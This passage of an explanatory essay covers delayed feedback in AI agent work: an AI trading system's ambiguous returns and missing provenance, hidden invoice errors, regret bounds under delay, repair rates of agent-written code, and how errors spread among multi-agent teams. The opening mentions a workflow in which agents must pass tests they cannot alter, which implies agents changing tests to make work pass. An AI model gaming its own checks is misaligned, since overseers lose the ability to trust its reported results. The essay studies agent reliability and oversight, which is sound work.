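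Liu and Chen presented the 94 days as support for a new workflow in which agents must satisfy strict tests they can't alter. The first version of this workflow entered the code on 24 February 2026, and the record ended on 27 February, so the workflow could have influenced at most four of the 94 days. In October, Liu and Chen added a warning that the returns don't measure the workflow's contribution, but the body of the revised paper still credits the workflow with the improvement.

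### A good year with a terrible spring

The second paper, *OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026), follows the account for a full year and draws much more cautious conclusions.

| Period | Trading days | Account | CSI 300 | Sharpe ratio | Alpha per year | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 94 | +13.2% | +1.5% | 2.06 | +30.1% | 0.033 |
| March to June 2026 | 82 | −14.8% | +5.7% | −2.81 | −58.1% | 0.018 |
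| July to September 2026 | 65 | +15.2% | −12.5% | 3.69 | +76.5% | 0.002 |
| Full year | 241 | +11.1% | −6.1% | 0.67 | +14.5% | 0.275 |

The account beat the index by 17 percentage points over the year, but its alpha was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate has a standard error of about 13 points, so alpha would have had to reach roughly 26% to pass the usual test. The system may still have skill, because a real alpha of 10% would also be hard to detect in one year.

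The three shorter periods all have small p-values, but Liu and Chen chose the boundaries after seeing the returns. Dividing a jagged line at its turning points produces steep segments even if the line is random.

The spring loss may also be due in large part to the kind of shares the system held. Liu and Chen added rough measures of three investment styles to the regression, based on how heavily shares trade, how much they have recently risen and how much their prices fluctuate. The estimated alpha for March to June then shrank from −58% to −25%, and was too uncertain to rule out zero. The account still lost 14.8%, but the loss could reflect a style that was performing poorly at the time as well as bad choices of individual shares.

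To see what luck alone might produce, Liu and Chen simulated 5,000 portfolios that ranked shares at random. Only 51 of them matched or beat the real account over the year, which makes the system look unusually good. In June, only 272 did as badly or worse, a result that looks unusual for a single month, but June was the worst of the twelve. If each month independently had a 5.44% chance of such a result, about half of all years would include at least one month that bad.

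The yearly figure also doesn't mean there was a 1% probability of luck, because the random portfolios ignored some trading restrictions and had no lasting preference for one style. A portfolio that favours one style all year can do far better or worse than the random ones without any skill at choosing shares.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the trading account gained 27.8%, while a separate portfolio of cash, an index fund, bonds and gold gained 30.6%. This simpler comparison gives further reason for caution, but Liu and Chen offer it only as informal context because the two carried different risks.

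### Which version lost the money?

If the system did choose badly in the spring, its owners would want to know which part to repair, but their archive doesn't show which version made the choices. They recorded seven changes between 10 March and 28 June, including new code for loading predictions, new ways of combining the models' scores and a round of retraining. The dates show when someone recorded each change, not when the trading system began using it. The surviving run records cover only part of the year and don't connect each recommendation with the code, settings and model files that produced it.

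Finding the responsible agent is already difficult within one recorded run. In this case, nobody can establish that the same system was running throughout. The failure in spring and the better result in summer may come from different versions rather than from one model that recovered, and the records don't show that a repair caused the improvement.

Human decisions also affected the account's return. The system proposed first choices and alternates, and people sometimes bought an alternate. On 27 February an owner sold some shares to raise cash for a purpose unrelated to the strategy. The system also had no rule for shares that leave the index. One such share was sold late, and another was bought after its removal. A profit or loss on any of these trades is weak evidence about the agents' advice.

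Liu and Chen checked several plausible explanations against the records:

- Purchases in May might have caused June's loss of 9.2%. Shares that had entered the account in May contributed 2.8 points of it, but shares that were not in the account at the end of May contributed 5.1 points.
- The system might have traded too much. If it had simply kept its shares from 2 March, it would have lost 16.7% by the end of June instead of 15.5%. Keeping the shares it held on 1 April would have reduced the loss from then on from 12.0% to 7.3%.
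- The trouble might have begun with the 4.3% loss in March. But the index lost 5.5% that month, and an equal investment in all the eligible shares would have lost 6.1%.

None of these checks identifies a cause, but they rule out simple versions of each explanation. Changing only the starting date reverses the conclusion about trading too much, which is a reason to be wary of any explanation that rests on a single comparison.

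### Four levels of evidence

Liu and Chen call the distance between knowing a result and knowing its cause the outcome–diagnosis gap. They sort claims about a failure into four levels, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

| Level | What someone claims | Records it needs | QuantPits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome | This happened | Returns, holdings and payments into and out of the account | The account lost 14.8% from March to June |
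| 2. Symptom | The output was worse than a stated comparison | Dated recommendations, prices, and a fixed comparison and time span | In April and June, the median recommended share trailed the average eligible share by about 2 points over ten trading days |
| 3. Faulty part | This component misbehaved | Logs from inside the component, and a comparison with its proper behaviour | Not established |
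| 4. Root cause | This fault or change caused the loss | An experiment, or a well-founded estimate of what would have happened without it | Not established |

A claim about a particular version also needs proof that this version was running. Provenance, the record of which version, data and agent produced an output, is meant to supply that proof. Liu and Chen propose storing every recommendation with the time its information became available, the code and settings, the exact model files, the competing candidates and their scores, and what people did with the advice.

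Liu and Chen would begin by linking each recommendation to the run that produced it and to a saved copy of everything that run used, and by linking each completed trade to a recommendation or marking it as a human decision. A pointer to "the latest model" isn't enough, because it will lead to a different model after the next update. A missing link should stay marked as missing, because someone who fills it in later from current files may attach the wrong version. Liu and Chen haven't yet tested whether these records lead to better diagnoses.

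Even perfect provenance does not reach the fourth level. If the records proved that the new prediction loader had produced every recommendation in June, the owners would still not know what the old loader would have recommended. But if they had also saved June's inputs, they could run the old loader on them and compare the two lists of shares. QuantPits is too small to move prices much, so they could estimate what the old loader's list would have earned. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar replay for agents that diagnose technical faults. Its method stores the agents' evidence, plans and changes of plan, so engineers can try a new model or prompt on old cases without affecting the live system.

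### When a failure does point to its cause

The trading benchmark in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) provides an example of evidence at the fourth level. Wang had AI models trade on recorded American share prices, then changed one thing at a time. Agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, but removing all headlines changed their returns by only −0.3 percentage points on average (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). An agent's stated reason for a trade is therefore poor evidence of what made the trade succeed or fail.

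Another change, Jackson Wang's prompt rule requiring 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, reduced one model's share in stocks by an average of 30 percentage points, with a reduction in all six comparisons. Replays need repeating, however, because a second run with the same model, period and random seed ended an average of 5.4 percentage points away from the first. A single replay of QuantPits's spring could therefore easily mislead its owners.

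Liu and Chen summarise their case as "Reality Is an Oracle, Not a Debugger". The claim that reality is not a debugger fits markets better than it fits many software failures, because nobody can restart a market to see what would have happened with one part changed. When the key-value store ran out of memory, the failure led its developers almost directly to the missing requirement, because it had an obvious symptom and would happen again under the same conditions. Engineers can also break a part of a test system on purpose to learn what its failure looks like.

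The first half needs a qualification too, because Liu and Chen use "oracle" to mean a source of actual outcomes, not a complete standard of correctness. An outcome shows whether the account made or lost money, but not whether the decision behind it was sound. Persuasion can't change the market's results, but people still choose the period, the comparison and the explanation, and each of these choices can make the system look better than it is.

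The supermarket chain would face the same difficulty if its freezers ran empty in July. It could check the cause only if it had kept the forecast, the version of the program that made it, the data that program used and the orders that people finally placed. If the purchasing manager had cut the orders for forty shops by hand and nobody had recorded it, the chain would blame the agents for the shortage even though those orders hadn't followed their forecast.

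## What does waiting for feedback cost?

Even if a supermarket chain can trace every empty freezer to its cause, it does so in July, when much of the season is over. Waiting causes four problems: the agents keep producing faulty work until somebody notices, the work looks better than it is in the meantime, developers learn more slowly which methods succeed, and old mistakes may take more effort to repair.

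These costs are easier to see in a daily job than in the chain's ice cream forecast, which it makes only once a year. Suppose the chain's agents also process 100 supplier invoices a day and get 5% of them wrong. Suppliers or accountants notice the mistakes 30 days later on average.

### Faulty work produced in the meantime

If every mistake took exactly 30 days to surface, the number of faulty invoices before the first signal would be

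output rate × fault rate × delay = 100 × 0.05 × 30 = 150

In practice, some mistakes surface within days and others take months, so the first complaint may arrive much earlier. If an undiscovered mistake has the same chance of surfacing each day, the chain has an even chance of hearing about one within three days, after about 15 faulty invoices. But a single complaint doesn't show that one invoice in twenty is wrong, and few managers would stop the system because of it. The formula is still useful for estimating the long-run backlog, which is about 150 undiscovered mistakes once the agents have worked for several months.

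The number of undiscovered mistakes depends equally on the output rate, the fault rate and the feedback delay, so halving the delay helps as much as halving the fault rate. Agents mainly increase the output rate. If they make half as many mistakes per invoice as a clerk but work ten times as fast, they leave five times as many undiscovered mistakes for the same delay.

### Counting silence as success

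Until a mistake surfaces, the invoice looks correct. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution, the pattern that results when a mistake's chance of surfacing is the same every day. After T days of steady work, with an average delay of m days, the share of all mistakes so far that have surfaced is

1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

With m = 30, the chain knows about only 15% of the errors after ten days. By then the agents have processed 1,000 invoices and got 50 wrong, but the chain knows about seven or eight of these, so the observed fault rate is 0.75% instead of 5%.

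| Days since launch | Faulty invoices | Known to the chain | Still hidden | Observed fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 0.75% |
| 30 | 150 | 55 | 95 | 1.8% |
| 90 | 450 | 307 | 143 | 3.4% |
| 365 | 1,825 | 1,675 | 150 | 4.6% |

The true rate is 5% throughout, but the observed rate rises sixfold over the year, so a manager could conclude that the agents are getting worse. Comparing versions is even riskier. Suppose the chain installs a new version on day 90 that makes mistakes at the same rate as the old one. Ten days later, the observed fault rate is 3.9% for the old version's invoices and 0.75% for the new version's. The new version seems to have removed four fifths of the mistakes, but only because its invoices are newer.

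Advertisers have the same problem, because a purchase may come weeks after an advertisement. *Display advertising* (2017) gives a range of a few milliseconds to months for the delay between a click and its outcome. The standard correction, from Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), estimates how likely a purchase is together with how long purchases take. It counts a user who hasn't bought anything as a non-buyer only once enough time has passed.

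The same idea works for the invoices. Let p be the chance that an invoice is faulty. The chance that nobody has complained about it after d days is

(1 − p) + p × e^(−d/m)

The first term covers correct invoices, and the second covers faulty ones whose mistakes haven't surfaced. If the chain already knows the average delay, it can estimate the fault rate for the whole pile by dividing the observed fault rate by the share of mistakes that should have surfaced by now, which gives 0.75%/0.15, or 5%.

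The formula also shows that a short period without complaints is weak evidence that an invoice is correct. An invoice has a 5% chance of being wrong when the agents finish it. After 10 days without a complaint, the chance is still 3.6%. It falls to 1.9% after 30 days and 0.3% after 90 days.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the delay. If mistakes take 60 days to surface on average, only 8% of them show in the first ten days, and an accountant who assumes 30 days will estimate a fault rate of 2.6% instead of 5%. Early data can't reliably show which delay is right, because a few mistakes that surface quickly produce much the same complaints as many that surface slowly. The estimate is also imprecise because the number of complaints is small. When 7.5 are expected, the actual count can easily be five or ten, which would give estimates of 3.3% or 6.7%.

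Developers who keep retraining a model on such outcomes must either wait for complete outcomes, which leaves the model behind current conditions, or train at once, which counts pending purchases as failures. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) compares five ways of scoring a model's errors during training, including Chapelle's.

### Faults that never surface

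In advertising, a user who never buys anything really is a non-buyer. An invoice that never causes a complaint may still be wrong, however, because a supplier will probably complain about being paid too little but may keep quiet about being paid too much.

Suppose 40% of the agents' mistakes are overpayments that nobody reports. The observed fault rate settles at 3%, however long the chain waits. Chapelle's correction also gives 3%, because it estimates how many invoices will eventually cause a complaint. To estimate the unreported mistakes, the chain would have to check a random sample of the invoices that caused no complaint. In the long run about 2% of those invoices are wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about four mistakes.

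Faults also stay hidden in work that nobody uses. An error in an unread report does no visible harm, and a bug in year-end accounting code can't show up before December. A system with few known failures may therefore be reliable, or it may have few users. The number of failures per use is more informative than the number per day since release.

### Learning from late verdicts

Late verdicts also slow down improvement. Suppose the chain can process its invoices with either of two AI models and chooses one each morning. Thirty days later, it learns how each model would have scored that day, from 0 to 1. The chain's regret is the total score it would have had by always using the better model, minus the score it actually had. Suppose also that the chain has a method of choosing that would keep its regret below √n over n days if feedback came without delay, or at most 32 over 1,000 days.

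Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, studied the hardest version of this problem, in which the scores may follow any pattern, including one that an adversary chose. Their solution for a delay of τ days is to run τ + 1 separate copies of the method in rotation. With a delay of 30 days, the first copy chooses on days 1, 32, 63 and so on, and always knows the result of its last choice before it makes the next. If f(n) is the limit on regret without delay, the new limit is

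(τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)) = 31 × √(1,000/31) ≈ 176

The delay has multiplied the limit by √31, or about 5.6. If the original method was the best possible, no other strategy can guarantee a lower regret, even though the copies never share what they learn. This is because an adversary could keep the scores the same for 31 days and change them just as the first verdicts arrive.

The cost is much lower if each model's scores vary randomly around an average that stays the same. A verdict is then as useful after 30 days as it would have been at once. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, give a method for this case that stores late verdicts in a separate queue for each option and uses them when they are needed. The extra regret for an inferior option is at most its average shortfall times the largest number of its verdicts still outstanding at once. If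 the worse model scores 0.2 less per day, a 30-day delay adds at most

0.2 × 30 = 6

which raises the limit from 32 to 38. Delay thus multiplies the limit on regret when conditions may change in any way, and only adds to it when they stay the same on average. Joulani and colleagues believe that this difference is real, but they could not prove that delay must cost so much when the learner sees only the score of the option it chose.

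Most agents' work falls between these two cases. Suppliers change their invoices now and then, and developers replace the models every few months. A complaint made in May about a version from March may no longer apply, or it may concern a fault that every later version still has.

The delay in these formulas is measured in decisions, not days. If the chain chose a model separately for each of its 100 daily invoices, about 3,000 choices would be waiting for a verdict at any time. After 1,000 days of arbitrary changes, the limit on regret would be about 0.17 per choice, almost the same as with one choice a day. The agents would have made 100 times as many choices without learning any faster, so the total loss could be 100 times as large.

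### Is a late repair more expensive?

Many engineers believe that a mistake costs more to fix the longer it stays in a system. The software engineer Barry Boehm published early evidence for this in 1976. His 1981 book combined figures from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and showed costs rising up to 100-fold on large projects before the software reached its users. People from Toshiba and IBM later reported that repairs after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, respectively. The usual explanation is that people keep building on a mistake. One wrong sentence in the requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions.

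The belief that delayed issues are harder to resolve is stronger than the evidence for it. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found only nine sources with data from real projects, and nearly all later authors relied on Boehm's book or related work. One published table cites nine "studies" of the effect, but only one used real project data, and several were invented examples. The raw data behind the highest ratios are no longer available.

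Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and noted when each mistake arose and when they removed it. The table gives the median number of minutes per repair.

| When developers removed the mistake | Mistakes in requirements | Mistakes in code |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 13 | 10 |
| Test of a single part | 10 | 12 |
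| Test of the combined parts | 33 | 14 |
| Test of the whole system | 24 | 13 |

None of the differences in this table was statistically significant. The only significant difference in the whole study was a threefold increase for mistakes from the planning phase. If anything, the method was biased toward finding an increase, because it divided all the time spent in a testing phase by the number of mistakes found there. A slow test that found few mistakes therefore gave a high average time per mistake.

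These results refute a universal law of 100-fold increases, but smaller increases remain possible. Repair times varied widely, and the slowest tenth of repairs to requirements took at least 42 minutes in the first review and at least 126 in the test of the whole system. The projects were small, with a median duration of about two months, and all used a development process designed to find mistakes early. Two of the study's four authors worked for the institute that had created that process. Most importantly for agents' work, the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies had found large increases before delivery too. That is a good argument against those studies, but it doesn't show how much harm a failure does once customers depend on the software.

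The study also measures only the effort of repairing a mistake, which can stay constant while the effort of cleaning up after it grows. Suppose the chain's agents misread one supplier's tax rate. A programmer may need ten minutes to correct the code, whether the complaint arrives after a day or a month. But after a month the accountants have to check 3,000 invoices to find the wrong ones, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. This part of the rework grows in proportion to the delay, and can grow faster if other agents have used the faulty figures.

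### What happened to agents' code after release

Software provides the best evidence of how agents' work holds up in use, because public projects record every later change. Concern began with GitClear, a company that analysed about 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023. It reported that developers were undoing or rewriting more of their new code within two weeks as AI assistants spread. GitClear measured all code together, so its analysis can't show whether the AI-written lines caused the increase.

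Later studies compared agents' code with people's code from projects that use both. They examined pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that a project can accept, or merge. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched the 30 days after each merged pull request for a fix to at least one of the same files. People and an AI judge then decided whether the fix repaired that particular change. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every line that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and sorted later changes to those lines by purpose.

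Two other studies tracked events that can happen without a fault. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts, which undo an earlier change. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured how long lines of code in 215 projects stayed unchanged.

| Study | Event | Agents' code | People's code | Agents relative to people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull request needed a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Odds 1.62 times as high (1.10 to 2.39) |
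| Xia and Miller | Bug fix changed a line within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Rate 1.51 times as high (1.06 to 2.16) |
| Xia and Miller | Someone changed a line for any reason | 24.2% | 34.4% | Rate 1.11 times as high (0.85 to 1.45) |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% | Odds from 0.50 to 1.31 times as high |
| Rahman and colleagues | Someone changed a line before 2026 | 28.0% | 34.5% | Rate 0.83 times as high (0.75 to 0.93) |

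Both studies that looked for repairs found that agents' code needed more of them than people's code in the same projects. The absolute difference is modest, at about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests. Confirming the fixes was essential because most of the later changes that first looked like fixes repaired something else. Before confirmation, 20.9% of the agents' pull requests and 14.7% of the people's seemed to have needed a fix.

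Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted arrived within a week. They didn't count fixes made after 30 days or to a different file, so this doesn't mean that half of all faults surface within a week.

The third row of the table shows how newer code can mislead. Overall, agents' lines had changed less often than people's, but they were also newer on average, so they had had less time to change, and they were unevenly spread across projects. When Xia and Miller allowed for the lines' age and compared code within each project, the agents' advantage disappeared. Their method, survival analysis, treats an unchanged line as a case whose outcome isn't known yet, much as Chapelle treats a user who hasn't bought anything yet.

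Codex's pull requests were reverted at half the human rate and Devin's at a somewhat higher rate than human ones, which suggests large differences between products. But Kraishan counted any revert that touched a pull request's most-changed file, and some of those reverts probably undid other people's changes. The human pull requests also came only from 810 projects that used both, while at least 8,000 of Codex's 17,756 came from other projects. If those other projects rarely revert anything, the comparison makes Codex look better than it is.

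Whether agents' lines appear to last longer depends heavily on the weighting. The result in the last row weights every pull request equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, the difference is no longer significant, because a few very large pull requests dominate. The largest human pull request alone added more than 34,000 lines.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the same group, tests how much such choices matter by analysing one set of code in 88 ways. Code from closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged longer than people's code. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code changing sooner than people's. Those comparisons treated every line as independent, although one later change often affects hundreds of lines in a project. After a correction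 for this, only three still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. The paper also finds that the higher rate of bug fixes reported by Xia and Miller depends on the method used to identify bug fixes. The conclusion that agents' code needs more repairs is therefore plausible but not firm.

None of these measures is a direct measure of correctness. Developers change good code to add features, and they leave bad code alone if nobody runs it. A line that survives for a year may be correct, or it may contain a fault that never surfaces.

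### Who does the repairs

Studies have reported different results on who repairs agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also wrote 69.6% of the confirmed fixes. Xia and Miller traced bug fixes on agents' lines and found that people made more than half of them, and Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later changes of any kind. The first study counted whole pull requests within a month and the other two counted changes to lines over a longer period, so all three may be right. An agent's name on a repair also doesn't show who found the fault, and a maintainer may have spent an afternoon looking for it before asking the agent to fix it.

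Repairs may also take up a growing share of maintainers' work. Xia and Miller found that when agents had written 10 percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a change in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher. If repairs made up 20% of all changes, that would raise their share to about 21%. The difference in odds was about the same when they counted only changes made by people. The link may not be causal, because projects that rely on agents may differ in other ways, such as how fast they release new features.

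Early review might reduce this load. Projects that merged 10 percentage points more of their pull requests without review had about 6% more maintenance of agents' code relative to people's code. But the six project characteristics in this analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller also suggest that weak testing adds to the load, but their own estimate is in the opposite direction and is not statistically significant.

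Delayed feedback also affects this research. Three of the four data sets contain only pull requests from before August 2025, and the findings appeared in 2026, when developers had already moved to newer models. If the newer agents make different mistakes, the figures describe older agents that few people still use.

### When waiting is cheap

Waiting does little harm when failures show quickly or the volume is low. The key-value store ran out of memory within 30 seconds, before anybody had stored real data in it. If the chain's agents handled five invoices a day instead of 100, the long-run backlog would be seven or eight undiscovered mistakes instead of 150.

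The chain can keep the volume low until the first verdicts arrive. If the agents process only ten invoices a day in their first month, they make about 15 mistakes, and five or six of them surface by the end of that month. That is too few to measure the fault rate precisely, but enough to show that the agents aren't ready to process all the invoices.

Work that people can easily undo may not need an early check at all. Suppose an accountant's check costs $2 per invoice and catches 80% of the mistakes, and 5% of the invoices are wrong. Let h be the average loss that the chain avoids by catching a mistake now instead of waiting for a complaint. Checking every invoice pays off if

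0.05 × 0.8 × h > $2

which means that h must exceed $50. If a supplier who received too little simply adds the difference to the next bill, h may be close to zero, and the chain can wait. For an overpayment that nobody will ever report, h is the whole amount.

The ice cream forecast could fall on either side of this line, depending on how often the chain orders. A chain that reorders every week will notice a bad forecast in the first warm week of June and lose a few days' sales. If it has to order the whole summer's supply in January, it can't use what it learns from July's sales until the following year.

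## How do errors spread among agents before a correction arrives?

While the supermarket chain waits for complaints, faulty invoices pile up even if no mistake causes another. In a multi-agent system, mistakes can also spread, as may have happened when provers reused lemmas from refuted proofs. If the planner agent misreads a sales file, the coder agent may fit the forecasting program to the wrong figures, and the reviewer agent may check the forecast against those same figures. But a later agent may notice the mistake and fix it.

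### Ten steps in a row

The simplest model is a chain of steps that must all succeed. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of ten agents that each succeed 98% of the time:

0.98^10 = 0.817

The chain succeeds only 81.7% of the time. The article adds a check after each step that catches 90% of the failures. This raises each step's success rate to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.998, and the chain's to 98%, assuming that the system repairs every failure it catches and never rejects good work. The 90% is also optimistic for the checks the article recommends, which mainly test the form of a message, such as the type and range of each value. Such a check would stop a forecast of −40 tubs, but not a forecast of 400 tubs when customers will want 600.

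The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, that no later step repairs an earlier mistake and that every step is essential. Dropping the independence assumption can't make the result much worse. If each of ten steps fails on 2% of jobs, at most 20% of jobs can contain a failure, so the chain succeeds at least 80% of the time however the failures are related. If all the steps fail on the same jobs, it succeeds 98% of the time, so shared errors make a chain more reliable even though they weaken a vote. A bigger risk is that each step's 98% success rate may come from tests on clean inputs, which an agent in a team doesn't always get.

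Recovery can change the result much more. In Han's experiment, 43 of 72 runs ended with the right answer although one mechanism was broken. Suppose that each step spoils correct work 2% of the time and repairs faulty work 20% of the time. If c is the chance that the work is correct after t steps, the chance after the next step is

0.98c + 0.2(1 − c)

A chain with recovery is correct 92% of the time after ten steps and 91% after 100. Without recovery, the chain is correct 13% of the time after 100 steps.

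### One agent's error or everyone's

Real teams can do much better or much worse than the chain calculation suggests, depending on where an error enters. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of team on questions that require facts from several documents, and inserted false information. They ran each team with three Qwen models of different sizes. When the false information was in the input all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the false information, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

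The other agents therefore contained most of the damage from a single faulty input, but they had little protection against an error they all received. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, yet its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained the error. For the supermarket chain, leaving unmet demand out of a sales file is this kind of error, because every agent reads the file.

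Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would travel. They ran each task with and without the error, and another AI model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed. From these scores they estimated how much of a change each agent passes on, and combined the estimates along the paths between agents. For example, if two agents in a row each pass on half of the change they receive, a quarter remains. The method ranked the experimental conditions well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a method that ignored the steps in between. It was only slightly better than that method at predicting the size of the changes.

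### Does it matter how the agents are organised?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the widely quoted claim that a badly organised team multiplies errors 17 times. The paper compares single agents with four kinds of team, and its revised version covers 260 combinations of model, organisation and benchmark. The six benchmarks include financial analysis, web research, office tasks and crafting objects in Minecraft. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, and most teams had three working agents.

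| Organisation | How the agents work | Error amplification | Success rate | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system combines their results at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs agents that also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |
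| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu's (2026) summary for Google, describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, only 1.18 times as often as single agents, which failed 53.4% of the time. A reader could easily conclude from the description that independent teams fail 17 times as often, but that is impossible because their failure rate would exceed 100%.

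A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also rules out that reading. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job and each fails with probability p. If any failure ruins the job, the job fails with probability at most np, so a team of three fails at most three times as often as one agent.

Kim and colleagues estimated the factor of 17.2, a "trace-level" measure, from the text of the agents' records. An earlier version of the paper gave the same values but defined the factor as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. In the paper's counts of factual errors, by contrast, teams in which agents checked each other's work or a coordinator checked it made 22.7% fewer errors than a single agent on average, and independent teams made only 4.6% more. A centralised team has an amplification factor of 4.4 even though checking reduced its factual errors.

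The factor also did not significantly predict success by itself once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the task and team. The earlier version, with 180 combinations, had found that amplification did more harm on tasks with many tools, but this effect disappeared in the larger data set. On the web research benchmark, newer models gave mixed results. Independent teams did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%), but slightly better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% against 34%).

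The type of task made a larger difference. Centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, probably because several agents could research different parts of a question at once. On Minecraft crafting, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and every kind of team did worse, with independent teams succeeding only 17% of the time. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the material and finished. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were immediately available, and only the third agent did necessary work. The study's best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, especially when that agent's success rate is above about 45%.

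Later work supports part of this account. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), ordinary teams gained little or got worse as they grew, but a different design kept improving up to 128 agents. Its agents publish findings for others to build on, read only a little of what others publish, and have no assigned jobs. Adding an agent that failed at every step hardly changed the results; a group with seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without it. However, the failing agent produced only error messages, which other agents can ignore, so an agent that publishes plausible falsehoods would be a harder test.

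### When an error grows

A coordinator can stop an error by checking it, but can also send it to everyone. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let β be the rate at which an agent passes the error to each neighbour in a round, and r the rate at which agents drop it. (The paper writes δ for r.) Let ρ be a number that measures how densely the agents are connected. While few agents hold the error, it spreads if

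βρ > r

Suppose six agents each pass an error to a given contact with probability β = 0.1 per round and correct their own errors with probability r = 0.3. The error spreads if βρ is greater than r, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. If all six agents talk to each other, ρ is 5, so βρ is 0.5 and the error grows by 20% per round. If five of them talk only to the sixth, a coordinator, ρ is √5, or about 2.2, so βρ is about 0.22 and the error dies out.

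This comparison assumes that all agents pass on errors equally readily, which need not be true. In the paper's experiments, errors spread quickly through teams with a central agent and more slowly through decentralised ones. Kim and colleagues report low amplification for centralised teams, which is compatible with this result if the coordinators in those teams checked more and forwarded less.

More capable models may not drop errors more often. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to stronger models writing more persuasive arguments, which make the other agents more likely to defer. If so, r can be close to zero in a capable team, and correction has to come from outside the team.

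### Correcting an old belief

A correction from outside may arrive after the agents have changed their minds. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, uses a mathematical model to ask whether such a correction can make things worse. Each agent holds a belief about a quantity, such as the number of tubs a shop will need. Its error is its belief minus the truth. A few agents always hold the truth, and the others update their errors in every round:

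e(t+1) = (I − ηL)e(t) − ηκe(t−δ) + ηg

The symbols have these meanings:

- e(t) is the list of the other agents' errors in round t.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged.
- L is a matrix that describes the connections. For each agent, it adds up the differences between its error and its neighbours' errors, with more weight on stronger connections. It counts the agents that hold the truth as neighbours with an error of zero.
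- η (eta) sets how far agents move in one round.
- κ (kappa) is the strength of the correction.
- δ (delta) is the delay in rounds, so e(t−δ) is the list of errors δ rounds ago.
- g is a constant push away from the truth by faulty agents.

In each round, an agent moves towards its neighbours' current beliefs, and the verifier pushes it against the error it had δ rounds earlier. Because the model assumes that any two connected agents influence each other equally, the errors of the whole team can be split into separate patterns, each with its own equation. The most dangerous pattern is an error that nearly all the agents share, since averaging does almost nothing to remove it. In the limiting case, and without the push from faulty agents, its size x follows

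x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t−δ)

where k = ηκ is the share of the old error that the verifier removes in each round. The error dies out only if

0 < k < 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2))

The limit on k is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two and about 0.285 for five. At the limit, the error swings above and below zero without growing or shrinking, and a full swing takes 4δ + 2 rounds. In one round, the error changes by at most 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)) times the height of the swing. The correction changes it by at most k times that height, so at the limit k equals 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)).

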